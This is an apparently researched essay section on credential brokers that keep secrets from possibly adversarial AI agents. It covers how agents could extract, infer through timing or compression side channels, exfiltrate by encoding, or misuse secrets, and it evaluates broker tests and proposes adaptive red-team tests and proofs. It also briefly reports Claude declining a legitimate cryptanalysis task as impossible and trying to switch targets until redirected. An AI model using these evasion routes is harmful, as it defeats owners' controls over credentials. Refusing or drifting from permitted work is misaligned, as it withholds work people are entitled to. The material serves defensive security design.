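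An approved service can still send the secret back to the agent. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put the agent and the broker in separate virtual machines isolated by the processor's hardware. They assume that the agent may be malicious from the start, and guarantee that it cannot read credentials "directly". But they warn that a service may leak credentials through a redirect or by echoing the request's headers. They add that a token that also requires a private key would reduce this risk, because the agent could not use a copy of the token without the key.

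Ghosh's proxy, like Docker's, searches each reply for the secret. It looks for the plain value and for four encoded forms, and replaces any match with a marker of the same length. It asks services not to compress their replies, and it refuses partial replies, because it could not search those reliably. The design is careful, but testing found three flaws in it:

- Replies with an unusual status code skipped the search.
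- A marker could combine with the text around it to recreate the secret.
- If one secret contained another, parts of the longer one could survive when a reply arrived in pieces.

Ghosh fixed these as well, but his filter, like Docker's, can still miss an encoding not on its list. If a service lets callers choose the format of its replies, an adversarial model may have some choice of encoding.

A filter that searches for the secret also misses the other members of *E*, such as session tokens, signed links and new keys, because they are different strings. A broker can search for known token formats instead, but services introduce new formats, and an agent often needs signed links to do its work.

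A safer approach is to give the agent less of the reply. If the broker performs a whole action, such as a push, it can return a few fixed fields, such as whether the push succeeded and the new version's identifier. An echoed header can't then reach the agent. The drawback is that whoever builds each action must also decide what the agent needs to know about the result. An agent that gets only "failed" from a rejected push will struggle to fix the problem.

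### How CapSeal performed in tests

*CapSeal* includes most of these protections. Its broker also removes credentials from replies and gets the calling process's identity from the operating system, so an agent can't simply claim to be a different one.

Jin and colleagues exclude root access and low-level side channels, but they allow for an adversary who controls remote services. No broker can hide a bearer token from the service that receives it, so if an approved service is hostile, keeping the token from the model depends on the filter for replies.

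*Airlock*'s guarantee still holds when the agent has root access to its own virtual machine and full control of the operating system there, because the broker's memory is in a separate virtual machine. The owner must trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the broker's machine. Abdollahi and colleagues support the guarantee with a security analysis, while their experiments test whether the system works and how fast it is.

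The scripted tests of *CapSeal* used three scenarios each for HTTP and SSH: a legitimate request, a prompt meant to extract the secret, and a prompt meant to get the secret used outside its permitted scope. The table shows the share of trials in which each attack succeeded against *CapSeal* and the two baselines without a broker, B1 and B2.

| Attack | B1 | B2 | *CapSeal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leakage | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
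| SSH key leakage | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HTTP unauthorized use | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH unauthorized use | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Only the first row shows the broker preventing anything. A script that always tries to reveal the key is a reasonable stand-in for a fully willing but unskilled adversary.

The SSH leakage test distinguishes the designs no better than the tests of unauthorized use do. If a system gives an agent an SSH key and the attack still never extracts it, the attack is too weak to test the protection.

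The 95% interval for unauthorized use has an upper bound of 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials without a success. If the true rate were 3.7%, an adversary would have about a 98% chance of at least one success in its next 100 attempts. A true rate of 1% is more consistent with the data, since it would produce no successes in 100 trials 37% of the time, but it would still give an adversary a 63% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts.

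Even these figures may be too generous, because the interval is calculated as if the trials were independent samples of the attacks an owner is worried about. If a script sends nearly the same request 100 times to software that follows fixed rules, the refusals after the first add little evidence. The interval then describes how reliably *CapSeal* refuses that request, but an adversarial model would send a different one.

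### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues looked at many more of the direct paths. All five work for Corvic AI, and they tested the company's product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code names a connector, which is a stored link to one service, and the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox. On 27 September 2026 the researchers ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector to FRED, an economic data service.

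The secure result for each of the 16 probes was defined in advance, and every probe gave that result. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none matched the token formats searched for. The file in /proc that lists a process's environment was readable but contained no matching secret. None of 12 common credential files existed. The identity services of two cloud providers did not respond. Three echo services, which return whatever request they receive, showed no credential. With the GitHub connector attached, a call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a login, so the vault had not sent the GitHub token there.

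One strength of the study is its positive control. A sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing, so Kenney and colleagues checked that an authenticated request to GitHub worked. The request succeeded even though the code that made it contained no credential.

The FRED connector failed because the vault was set up to put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address and rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues reasonably treat this as a configuration error with a secure outcome, but it also weakens half of the evidence on destinations. The echo services showed no credential in the FRED experiment, but without a successful request, we can't tell whether the vault correctly withheld the key or was not attaching it to anything. The GitHub experiment does not have this problem. Correcting the FRED connector would create another risk, because it would put the key in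 the web address, and web addresses often end up in logs.

The detection method was also limited. The researchers looked for known token formats, which they acknowledge can miss unfamiliar ones. They also note that a timeout shows only that a cloud identity service was unreachable at that moment. A tester could address the first problem by storing a fake secret with a known value and searching everything the agent receives for that value and its encoded forms.

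The untested paths are more important for an adversarial model. Kenney and colleagues did not test chains of redirects, host names that change address after the check, a hostile service behind an approved connector, or whether an agent could capture a new token when the vault refreshes an old one. These are mostly the harder cases from the definition and the rules on destinations. Refreshed tokens are especially important because they work in place of the secret, and a search for the original would not find them.

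### What fixed probes can show

Fixed probes are good at finding known mistakes. A single failure proves that a path to the secret is open, and a suite that runs after every change can stop an old flaw from returning. The Corvic probes would probably catch a token that a developer left in an environment variable, which is a common and serious error.

The 16 failed probes are much weaker evidence about an adversary that searches. If the researchers had drawn them at random from all the attacks that a model might try, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 17% of those attacks would work. They chose the probes by judgment, so they decline to give an interval. A searching model does not choose attacks at random either. It can study the failures, read the documentation, and focus on the parts of the design that look weakest, and it needs only one working attack.

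A larger suite helps if good designs score better on it than bad ones. Commey tested ZTAC against 74 attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. He checked actual effects, such as file contents and service logs, rather than trusting the broker's replies. A simple list of allowed tools let 66 of the attacks succeed. Adding the kind of sandbox that commercial agents use reduced this to 56, and ZTAC reduced it to 2. ZTAC held another 14 attacks for human review, so those failed only if the reviewer would refuse them. Commey also ran 14 versions with individual protections removed, to help show what each one contributes.

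In both successful attacks, the agent encoded a secret in traffic to an approved destination. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a credential, and encoding defeats the scan. Commey had excluded this case from the design's goals, which cover data that the agent is not allowed to read. The result is a good argument for brokers, because keeping a secret from an agent is much easier than stopping the secret from leaving once the agent has it.

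No model generated Commey's attacks, however, and the suite could test only what he thought of. While building it and reviewing the code, he found eight flaws in ZTAC itself. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, the problem the design was meant to solve. He fixed all eight, but finding that many suggests that a capable adversary with access to the code might find another, even one of the same kind.

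*Tracekit Box* gives a clearer comparison between scripted tests and fuzzing. All 13 of its scripted end-to-end checks passed. Two of them tested how secrets were handled. One confirmed that the real value reached the approved server in the right header, and the other confirmed that the proxy blocked the placeholder in a different header. Ghosh also used fuzzing, which generates many unusual inputs and checks that a property holds for all of them, for example that no secret survives in a reply. Fuzzing found nine flaws, including the four proxy flaws described above that could have exposed a secret. Neither scripted check on secrets covers the conditions needed to trigger any of those four.

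Fuzzing is still a narrow search. It varies the input to one component and tests a property someone has specified. A capable model might notice things that fuzzing would miss, such as a token that can be used to create a new key, or a log file outside the sandbox that later appears in a support ticket the agent can read.

### Adaptive tests and proofs

An adaptive test lets the attacker change its approach in response to what it sees. Ghosh says that no study has yet put a capable agent in *Tracekit Box* with instructions to get out. The tests of *CapSeal*, Corvic's vault and ZTAC don't do this for their systems either. Pluto Security's work on Managed Agents was more exploratory. Its staff examined the internals and tried several ways around the network controls, all of which failed. But the attackers were people working for a limited time, and the report describes their attempts only briefly.

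Kenney and colleagues suggest that the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against a vault. This would measure how often an outsider can misdirect an agent that has a vault. It would be less useful for studying an adversarial model, because the benchmark's attacks come from outsiders and target the agent, not the vault.

A better test would give a capable model a fake secret to find, the broker's documentation and source code, and notes from its earlier attempts. It would count obtaining a session token or new key as a success, as well as obtaining the original secret. It would also include a second broker with a deliberate flaw. If the model failed to find that flaw, its failure against the real broker would be weak evidence that the broker is secure, for the same reason that *CapSeal*'s SSH results are weak evidence. The owner would need to repeat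 the test when a better model becomes available, since Gray Swan's results on prompt injection show how much a better attacker can change the outcome.

A proof could cover all the attacks within its assumptions at once, whatever the model's skill. For secrets, the natural property to prove is non-interference, which means that changing the secret makes no difference to what the agent receives. Let *r(a, s)* be what the agent receives after producing the outputs *a* when the secret is *s*. Non-interference requires that

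*r(a, s)* = *r(a, s′)*

for every *a* and for any two valid secrets *s* and *s′* that give the same access. If the agent would see exactly the same thing with either secret, nothing it sees can tell it which one the broker has. The secrets must both be valid because a service responds differently to an invalid token, and the agent is allowed to learn whether its request worked.

Nobody has to list every *a* to prove this. The usual method considers two copies of the system that differ only in the secret.

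1. At the start, the agent has received the same things in both copies.
2. Suppose this is still true after some number of steps. The agent has no basis for acting differently in the two copies, so consider the same next step in both.
3. Show, for each kind of step the system can take, that the agent again receives the same thing in both.
4. It follows that the agent can never distinguish the copies, however long it runs.

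*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which is about commitments that AI agents cannot break, uses the same method for a different purpose. It uses conditions on individual steps to show that an agent can't interfere with a protected system, and these conditions "do not require knowing how the agent chooses its requests". With an equivalent proof for a credential broker, nobody would have to guess what a clever model might try on the channels the proof covers.

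The third step is the difficult one because it must cover the service's reply, and the service has the secret. If the service echoes the token, the two copies produce different replies and the proof fails. The prover could assume that the service never does this, but then the proof depends on software that the broker's owner does not control. A filter helps only with the encodings on its list. If the broker returns only a few fixed fields, the prover need only assume that the service doesn't put secret-dependent values in them. New keys and session tokens need separate treatment, because a service could issue a fresh random token that is independent of *s*. Non-interference would then hold even though the agent had received a member of *E*.

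A proof also applies to a description of the software, which can differ from the software itself. The most serious flaw in *Tracekit Box* arose because the proxy and a later server could read the same request differently. A proof that assumed each request had a single destination would have missed it. Adaptive testing is most useful where a proof has to assume something about the service, the network or another program. An owner with a proof can direct the tests at its assumptions, and a successful attack then shows which assumption was wrong.

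## Whether the model can infer the secret

Non-interference means that changing the secret changes nothing the agent receives. It rules out inference only if "receives" covers everything the agent can observe. If a service sends the same text with either of two secrets but takes a millisecond longer with one, a proof of non-interference that considers only the text would succeed, but an agent with a clock could still tell the secrets apart.

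An agent can infer a secret without receiving it, often a piece at a time, from clues such as how long a reply took, how large it was, or which error came back. A filter that searches replies for the secret doesn't help, because no reply contains it.

In a side channel, the holder of the secret leaks information by accident, as the slow service does. A covert channel involves an insider who has the secret and sends it out deliberately, for example by varying its own delays to spell out a token. This sender can choose a strong signal and an error-correcting code. A listener on a side channel gets only what the holder happens to leak, although it can choose requests that make the leak more useful.

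### Lampson's confined program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. He wanted a guarantee that held for any program, including one written to leak.

Such a program could write the data to a file or send a message. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, or open and close files in a pattern that another program detects through "file in use" errors. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a program running at the same time notices the slowdown. Noise makes this last channel slower, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code still gets the data through reliably as long as the load has any effect on the other program.

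Lampson's program has a secret and tries to leak it, whereas an agent behind a broker lacks the secret and tries to obtain it. His problem is still useful as a worst case. If a program can deliberately send at most ten bits through a channel, a broker can't accidentally leak more than ten bits through it. Lampson's problem also applies directly once an agent has stolen a secret and needs to get it out of the sandbox. The two attacks that succeeded against Commey's broker did this by encoding a secret in approved traffic.

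Lampson requires a confined program to keep no memory between calls, and any program it calls must be trusted or confined too. The caller must determine everything the program puts into the remaining channels, including its bill and its load on the machine. The operating system enforces this by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Lampson acknowledges that enforcement could be inefficient and offers a less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

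Agents fit these rules badly because their usefulness depends on calling other programs, and many keep notes between runs. Their owners are usually left with the easier alternative. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so a limit applies only to the channels someone has identified.

### A comparison that stops too early

In the textbook example of a timing leak, a service compares a submitted token with the correct one, character by character, and stops at the first mismatch. Each correct leading character adds another comparison, so the time to rejection reveals how many leading characters are correct.

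If a token has 40 characters, each drawn from 62 letters and digits, an attacker without the leak faces 62^40 possibilities, or about 5 × 10^71. With the leak, the attacker can work out one character at a time, which takes at most 62 × 40 = 2,480 guesses and 1,260 on average. The token is just as random as before, but each extra character now adds at most 62 guesses instead of multiplying the number of possibilities by 62.

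This leak requires a way to test guesses. Ordinary requests through a broker don't provide one, because the broker always attaches the correct token. The agent would have to send its guesses to the service as tokens. *CapSeal* prevents this for requests that go through it by rejecting any authorization header the agent supplies.

However, a broker can create a comparison by accident. A filter that searches replies for the secret compares it with text that the agent may have written, such as a comment the agent posted earlier and now reads back. If the filter masks only complete matches, the agent has to guess the whole secret at once. This protects a long random token but not a six-digit PIN, which has only a million possible values, because the masking would confirm the right one. If the filter's running time depends on partial matches, even a long token may be at risk. Fuzzing that checks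 whether a secret survives in a reply would miss both problems, because the filter still masks the secret correctly.

The standard remedy is a constant-time comparison, which checks every character before deciding. The service can also store a hash of the token, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and compare hashes instead. Changing one character of a guess changes its hash unpredictably, so the attacker can no longer learn from a partial match which characters to keep. Alternatively, a broker can hold every reply until a fixed deadline. Random delays are a weaker fix because an attacker can average them out, as Lampson's remark about noise implies.

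The size of compressed data can leak information, much as timing can. In 2012, the security researchers Rizzo and Duong demonstrated this with an attack called CRIME. Compression shortens repeated text, so if a program compresses a secret together with an attacker's text, an attacker who sees the length can tell whether the two have something in common. A broker would have this weakness if it compressed the real token together with the agent's text and the agent could see the resulting size. It can avoid the problem by not compressing them together.

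### Measuring time across a network

One character makes only a tiny difference in timing, but network delays may not hide it. *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that small timing differences in cryptographic operations can be measured over a network. The attack ran from another machine on the local network and recovered the 1,024-bit private key of a web server that used OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, after about 1.4 million queries. It worked because the server's decryption time depended slightly on how the number it received compared with a secret factor of the key.

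The server never output that key, and the attackers never had access to its memory. A broker that holds a signing key is exposed to the same kind of attack. The remedy was blinding, in which the server mixes a fresh random number into each computation so that the time it takes no longer depends on the sender's input in a way an attacker can use. Blinding slowed the server by a few percent, and OpenSSL made it the default.

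Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, found that an attacker could detect timing differences of 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and as little as 100 nanoseconds on a local network. Van Goethem and colleagues (2020), in *Timeless Timing Attacks*, largely avoided network noise by sending two requests that arrived together and checking which reply came back first. Because delays on the way affected both requests equally, they could detect differences of about 100 nanoseconds even over the internet.

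For an attacker who uses ordinary averaging, the number of measurements grows quickly as the signal shrinks. If individual timings have a standard deviation *σ* and the real difference is *d*, the attacker needs about

18 (*σ*/*d*)²

measurements of each guess for the difference to stand out at three standard errors. With *σ* and *d* both at 100 microseconds, that is 18 measurements per guess and at most about 45,000 requests for the 40-character token. If *d* is only one microsecond, it is 180,000 per guess and nearly 450 million requests in total.

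Comparing one character takes a modern processor about a nanosecond, so the textbook flaw is often impractical to exploit over a network. Slower operations, such as cryptographic calculations, database lookups, or an extra call to another server made only for some values, are a more realistic concern. A sandbox is often in the same data centre as its broker, or on the same machine, so the agent may be able to time replies at least as precisely as it could over a local network. Two programs on one processor can also share its caches, the small fast memories that speed up repeated work. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, used traces in the cache to reveal memory that the processor should have kept separate. Running the broker on a separate physical machine prevents leaks through a shared processor, but the agent can still time the broker's replies.

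### Counting the leaked bits

Few real systems leak exactly nothing, so it helps to measure how much they leak. This field is called quantitative information flow. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from the chance *V* that an attacker's best single guess is right. The attacker's uncertainty, in bits, is −log₂ *V*, and leakage is the amount by which the uncertainty falls:

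leakage = log₂ (*V* after ÷ *V* before).

For a random 128-bit token, *V* starts at 2^−128, so the uncertainty is 128 bits. If the leakage is zero, the observations haven't made the attacker's best guess any more likely to be right.

If each request leaks at most 0.01 bits, one request multiplies the agent's chance of guessing the 128-bit token by at most 2^0.01, an increase of about 0.7%. Over 1,000 requests, the limit is 10 bits, or a factor of 1,024, so the agent's best guess is right with a probability of at most 2^−118. Replacing the token after every 1,000 requests restarts the count. If the owner never replaces it, the limit reaches 128 bits after 12,800 requests, which takes less than four hours at one request per second. The agent wouldn't necessarily have the token by then, but the limit would no longer rule that out.

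The figure of 0.01 is only an illustration, but a broker could achieve a similar total by design. Suppose it releases replies on a fixed schedule and allows at most one of every 1,000 replies to be late, always by the same amount. Each set of 1,000 replies then has only 1,001 possible timing patterns, one with no late reply and 1,000 with one, so its timing can leak at most log₂ 1,001 bits, which is just under 10. *Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a more flexible system. It predicts when replies will be ready and releases them on that schedule, so timing leaks information only when a prediction fails. After a failure, it adjusts the schedule to limit further leakage. The drawback is that fast replies have to wait.

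The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The token is uniformly random. If a password starts with only 30 bits of uncertainty, losing 10 leaves about a million guesses.
- The limit holds for every request the agent could make, including requests it chooses after studying earlier replies. An average over ordinary traffic is not enough.
- It covers all the channels together, so a limit on timing doesn't account for reply sizes or error messages.
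- The count includes every agent that shares its results. A thousand runs that make one request each use up the same 10 bits as one run that makes a thousand.
- Each new token is independent of the old one, and the old one stops working.

The owner's choice of leakage measure also matters. If each reply from a service has a 1 in 12,800 chance of accidentally including the whole 128-bit token, the average leakage is 128 ÷ 12,800 = 0.01 bits per request, which seems to satisfy the limit. But after 1,000 requests, there is a 7.5% chance that the agent has the entire token. By Smith's measure, this is a leakage of about 124 bits, because the chance of a correct guess has risen from almost nothing to 7.5%. Smith made the same objection to averages, using the example of a program that reveals its whole secret one time in eight.

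### Why patience matters

An injected agent rarely collects this kind of evidence. The outsider has to write the instructions in advance, usually without knowing how the service's timing behaves, and can't adjust them without getting the measurements back. The planted text may also leave the context before the agent has enough data. An outsider who knows the system well could still plant a complete measuring script, and an agent could send 1,000 requests in minutes. But at a limit of 5,000 requests an hour, an attack on the scale of Brumley and Boneh's would take about 12 days.

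An adversarial model that works for the same owner every day could spread those 1.4 million requests over a year, at about 3,800 a day. If 100 agents shared their results, each would need to make only about 40 a day, which could pass for ordinary work. A per-session request limit would therefore do little to stop the attack. The owner would have to count requests for each secret across all agents and replace the secret when the count gets too high.

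Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives some evidence that models can do long, cumulative work of this sort. In one project, Claude Mythos Preview looked for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It found the main idea after three days and three substantive prompts, and produced about a billion tokens over the whole project. Agents reviewed earlier agents' discoveries and wrote reports for later ones.

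In the same project, Claude at first wouldn't engage with the problem because it considered an improvement impossible, and it later tried to switch to a different cipher. A researcher had to push it back to the task. This is evidence that a model wouldn't persist on its own, though it is weaker evidence about an adversarial model, which would have its own reason to continue. None of the credential searches and break-ins described earlier involved a side channel. The models guessed common passwords, inspected memory and used leaked credentials, all of which are much easier. A model would have more reason to try a side channel when a good broker has blocked the easier methods.

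### Secrets that mathematics protects

The limit on leaked bits doesn't apply to a private key whose public key the agent can see. In RSA, a common public-key system, the public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The number determines the primes, so by Smith's measure no uncertainty remains. The private key stays secret because finding the primes takes an enormous amount of computing.

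Brokers depend on this assumption in several ways. An agent that can request signatures from an SSH key sees the signatures and usually the public key. Some teams also keep encrypted passwords in code repositories that an agent can read. And every token that a broker sends to a service travels over an encrypted connection, which protects it from anyone who can record the traffic. If an agent could compute a key from any of these, it could do so without sending the broker a request, so the broker would have nothing to count or log.

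An ordinary API key is usually a random string with no public counterpart, so better mathematics doesn't help an agent infer the key if the agent has seen nothing computed from it.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic showed that a model could weaken one of these mathematical assumptions. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two years of expert review.

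HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if somebody could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, and Mythos Preview found one. The attack effectively halves the key's strength, so HAWK would need keys twice as large for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic reports that larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack.

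The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The researcher wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped with project management. If an agent secretly spent that much on a side project, the spending would probably show up on its owner's bill. But discovering an attack is the main cost, and later agents can use a published one for much less.

The attack doesn't endanger deployed credentials, because no production system uses HAWK. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the scheme as experimental. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The attack is specific to HAWK and doesn't apply to lattice cryptography in general.

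The AES result doesn't affect deployed credentials either. It speeds up the best attack on seven-round AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, but the full cipher has ten rounds. Even the seven-round attack needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

### The RSA records

RSA is widely used, but the numbers factored in September 2026 correspond to key sizes that are mostly obsolete. On 3 September, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. The previous record had stood since February 2020, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Scientific American reports that Lu gave very few details of his method, so it's unclear what part AI played. On 19 September, Stephen Weis used Claude to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896 (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*).

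Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude for the engineering work of adapting existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. The calculation took ten days and about as much computing as 30 GPUs do in a year. An agent couldn't do this inside an ordinary sandbox, but one with access to a company's GPU cluster might be able to.

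The standard running-time formula for the best publicly known factoring method suggests that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same estimate. Factoring one at the speed of Weis's calculation would take about a trillion GPU-years. The formula suggests a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder than RSA-896, which would mean roughly 900 GPU-years. Nobody has publicly factored one, but 1,000 GPUs could do it in about 11 months if the estimate is right. Certificate authorities stopped issuing website certificates for 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, but the keys may survive in old SSH accounts, embedded devices and internal systems.

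The table shows what the published results of July and September mean for different credentials.

| Credential | What an agent could compute it from | Effect of the published results |
|---|---|---|
| Random API key or bearer token | Nothing public | None |
| RSA key of 896 bits or fewer | Public key | Attackers with enough GPUs can recover it |
| RSA key of 1,024 bits | Public key | About 30 times the work of RSA-896, so unsafe for long-term use |
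| RSA key of 2,048 bits or more | Public key | No practical effect |
| Elliptic-curve key, such as most new SSH keys | Public key or signatures | None |
| HAWK key | Public key | Much weaker, but not in production use |
| Password in an AES-encrypted file | Ciphertext | None |

### Weaknesses without a name

Some of the table's public-key entries may already be out of date. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

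The US government has been similarly vague. The National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) confirmed in a press release that the discoveries affect some cryptographic systems now in use, but it named no algorithms. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's only statement doesn't name any either. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

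Both companies and the NSA urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and the companies say the new standards use different mathematics that lacks the same weaknesses. This suggests, but does not establish, that the findings affect older public-key systems, such as RSA or elliptic curves, rather than random tokens. The findings are separate from the lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. Those papers matter because NIST's main post-quantum standards use lattices, but *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai does not expect them to threaten today's encryption.

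An owner can't yet tell which private keys an adversarial model could compute using the unpublished methods, or how much computing power that would take. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. Those measures don't prevent another model from making the same discovery. The companies acknowledge this when they argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

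The risk that an agent can infer a broker's secret depends heavily on the type of credential. If the credential is a random token that expires in an hour, the agent has nothing to compute it from unless it can record the broker's encrypted traffic, and a token recovered from that traffic months later no longer works. A long-lived SSH key is more exposed because the agent may have had access to the public key for years, and a single successful calculation would yield a private key that still works.

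## What the model can do with a secret it does not hold

An agent that can neither read nor infer a secret can still have the broker use it. Hiding the secret limits copying, but a model that can direct the broker can act with the credential's permissions for as long as the broker carries out its requests.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol for agents' use of secrets, defines two ways for an attacker to win. Extraction means obtaining the secret or something that works in its place. Misuse means causing the service to perform an operation the user did not authorize. A design that completely prevents extraction may still do nothing to prevent misuse.

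Let *P* be the set of requests that a service would accept with the real token, and let *B* be the set that the broker is willing to send. An agent that holds the token can make any request in *P*. An agent behind the broker can make any request in

*P* ∩ *B*,

the requests that belong to both sets. Moving the token out of the sandbox does not shrink this set. Only the broker's rules do, and if the broker forwards everything, the agent can do as much during a run as if it held the token.

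### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example of misuse through an intermediary, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user presumably had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

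Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own permission, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users could legitimately write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

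Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a case where a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. If "privilege" means the ability to act at GitHub directly, every successful request through a broker fits this definition, because the broker's job is to act for an agent that lacks the token. Whether a request is legitimate therefore depends on what the owner meant to allow. The broker can enforce only its rules, and the agent can exploit any gap between those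 rules and the owner's intent.

### When the requester is the adversary

In a prompt injection, the agent is the deputy, using the user's authority to follow an outsider's instructions. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends checking at every tool call who delegated the authority and whether the content that prompted the action was entitled to prompt it. If a web page prompted the agent to change a repository's settings, the second check can block the change.

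An adversarial model makes the request on its own initiative, so the confused deputy is the broker rather than the model. Checking the content's origin can't detect this, because no outside content prompted the action.

Capabilities also help less here than in Hardy's case. Like Hardy's capability, a *CapSeal* handle specifies a target and carries permission to act on it, so the agent can't use it to borrow the broker's other authority. But the agent can still use the handle for a purpose the owner would reject. Hardy's user reached a file that was off limits, whereas an adversarial model may do all its damage with permissions the owner deliberately granted.

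One sensible precaution is for the broker to ignore the agent's reasons for a request. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Hartman (2026) has the agent state a target, an action and a justification. The broker must not consider the justification when deciding, and keeps it only for later investigation, so the agent gains nothing by writing a persuasive one. Hartman also suggests flagging requests that don't match the agent's task. That should work better against an injected agent than against an adversarial model, which can wait for a task that makes the request look normal.

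### Three brokers for one repository

The agent from the earlier example maintains one GitHub repository. Suppose its token also covers the company's other repositories and can change their settings, as coarse scopes often allow. The harm the agent can do then depends on what the broker checks.

The simplest broker restricts only the destination, forwarding any request to GitHub. Kenney and colleagues tested a restriction of this kind. The agent can still read the company's other private code, delete branches, change settings and publish private files. The proxy that Maiti describes also limits request rate and size. A rate limit slows bulk copying but doesn't stop a single destructive request. Jin and colleagues object to such proxies because they leave the agent with "broad routing power". The owner can issue a narrower token, but then GitHub provides the protection rather than the broker.

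A stricter broker checks each request's method and path. It can confine the agent to one repository and block the pages that manage settings and keys. This works only when the path shows what a request will do. But GitHub's GraphQL interface receives reads and writes at the same path, which is a good reason for Anthropic's proxy to reject it. All git pushes to a repository also go to one path, with the branch names inside the request body. From the method and path alone, the broker can't distinguish a push to a working branch from one that overwrites or deletes the main branch. To block the second kind, it has to read the body or rely on GitHub's branch protection.

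The strictest broker accepts only typed actions, such as "add these changes to the agent's branch" or "propose merging that branch, with this title and description". The broker builds the request itself, so the agent can't choose another branch or add a field. *CapSeal*'s request templates have a similar effect. The agent can no longer delete history, change settings or reach other repositories.

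The model still chooses the content, so it can push a backdoor or put private information in a description, where anyone with access can read it. The agent's code may also run in an automated build as soon as it arrives. The broker could refuse changes to the build's configuration, but the build normally runs the repository's tests, which the agent also writes. The owner therefore needs to keep powerful credentials out of any build that runs unreviewed code.

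### Tying permission to one operation

Typed actions still give the agent standing permission to perform a kind of action. *SUDP* can tie permission to a single operation instead:

1. The agent proposes an operation *o*, which specifies the credential, the method, the target and a hash of the request body.
2. The broker issues a random value *r* that works only once.
3. The user's device displays *o*. If the user approves, the device signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is a hash function, ‖ joins strings together, and the label marks what the signature is for. The device also releases a key that the broker needs to decrypt the stored secret.
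4. The broker recomputes β from the operation it received, verifies the signature, and performs the operation.

If the agent changes one character of *o* after the approval, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The agent can't reuse the approval either, because the broker accepts each *r* only once. Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of less than a millisecond per request, excluding the time a person takes to decide.

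The guarantee holds only if *o* includes every detail that affects what the service does. *SUDP* also lets a user approve repeated use for a period, which is convenient for reading an inbox but restores a standing permission. The broker also carries out a harmful operation if the user approves it, so much of the protection depends on whether an agent can persuade people to approve such operations.

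Yu and colleagues also rated four existing secret managers and proxies, including the one in Anthropic's deployment guide, and found that none ties a user's approval to a specific operation. They wrote the criteria themselves and their own protocol scored best, but this finding is plausible because a placeholder proxy typically requires approval for a destination only once, in advance.

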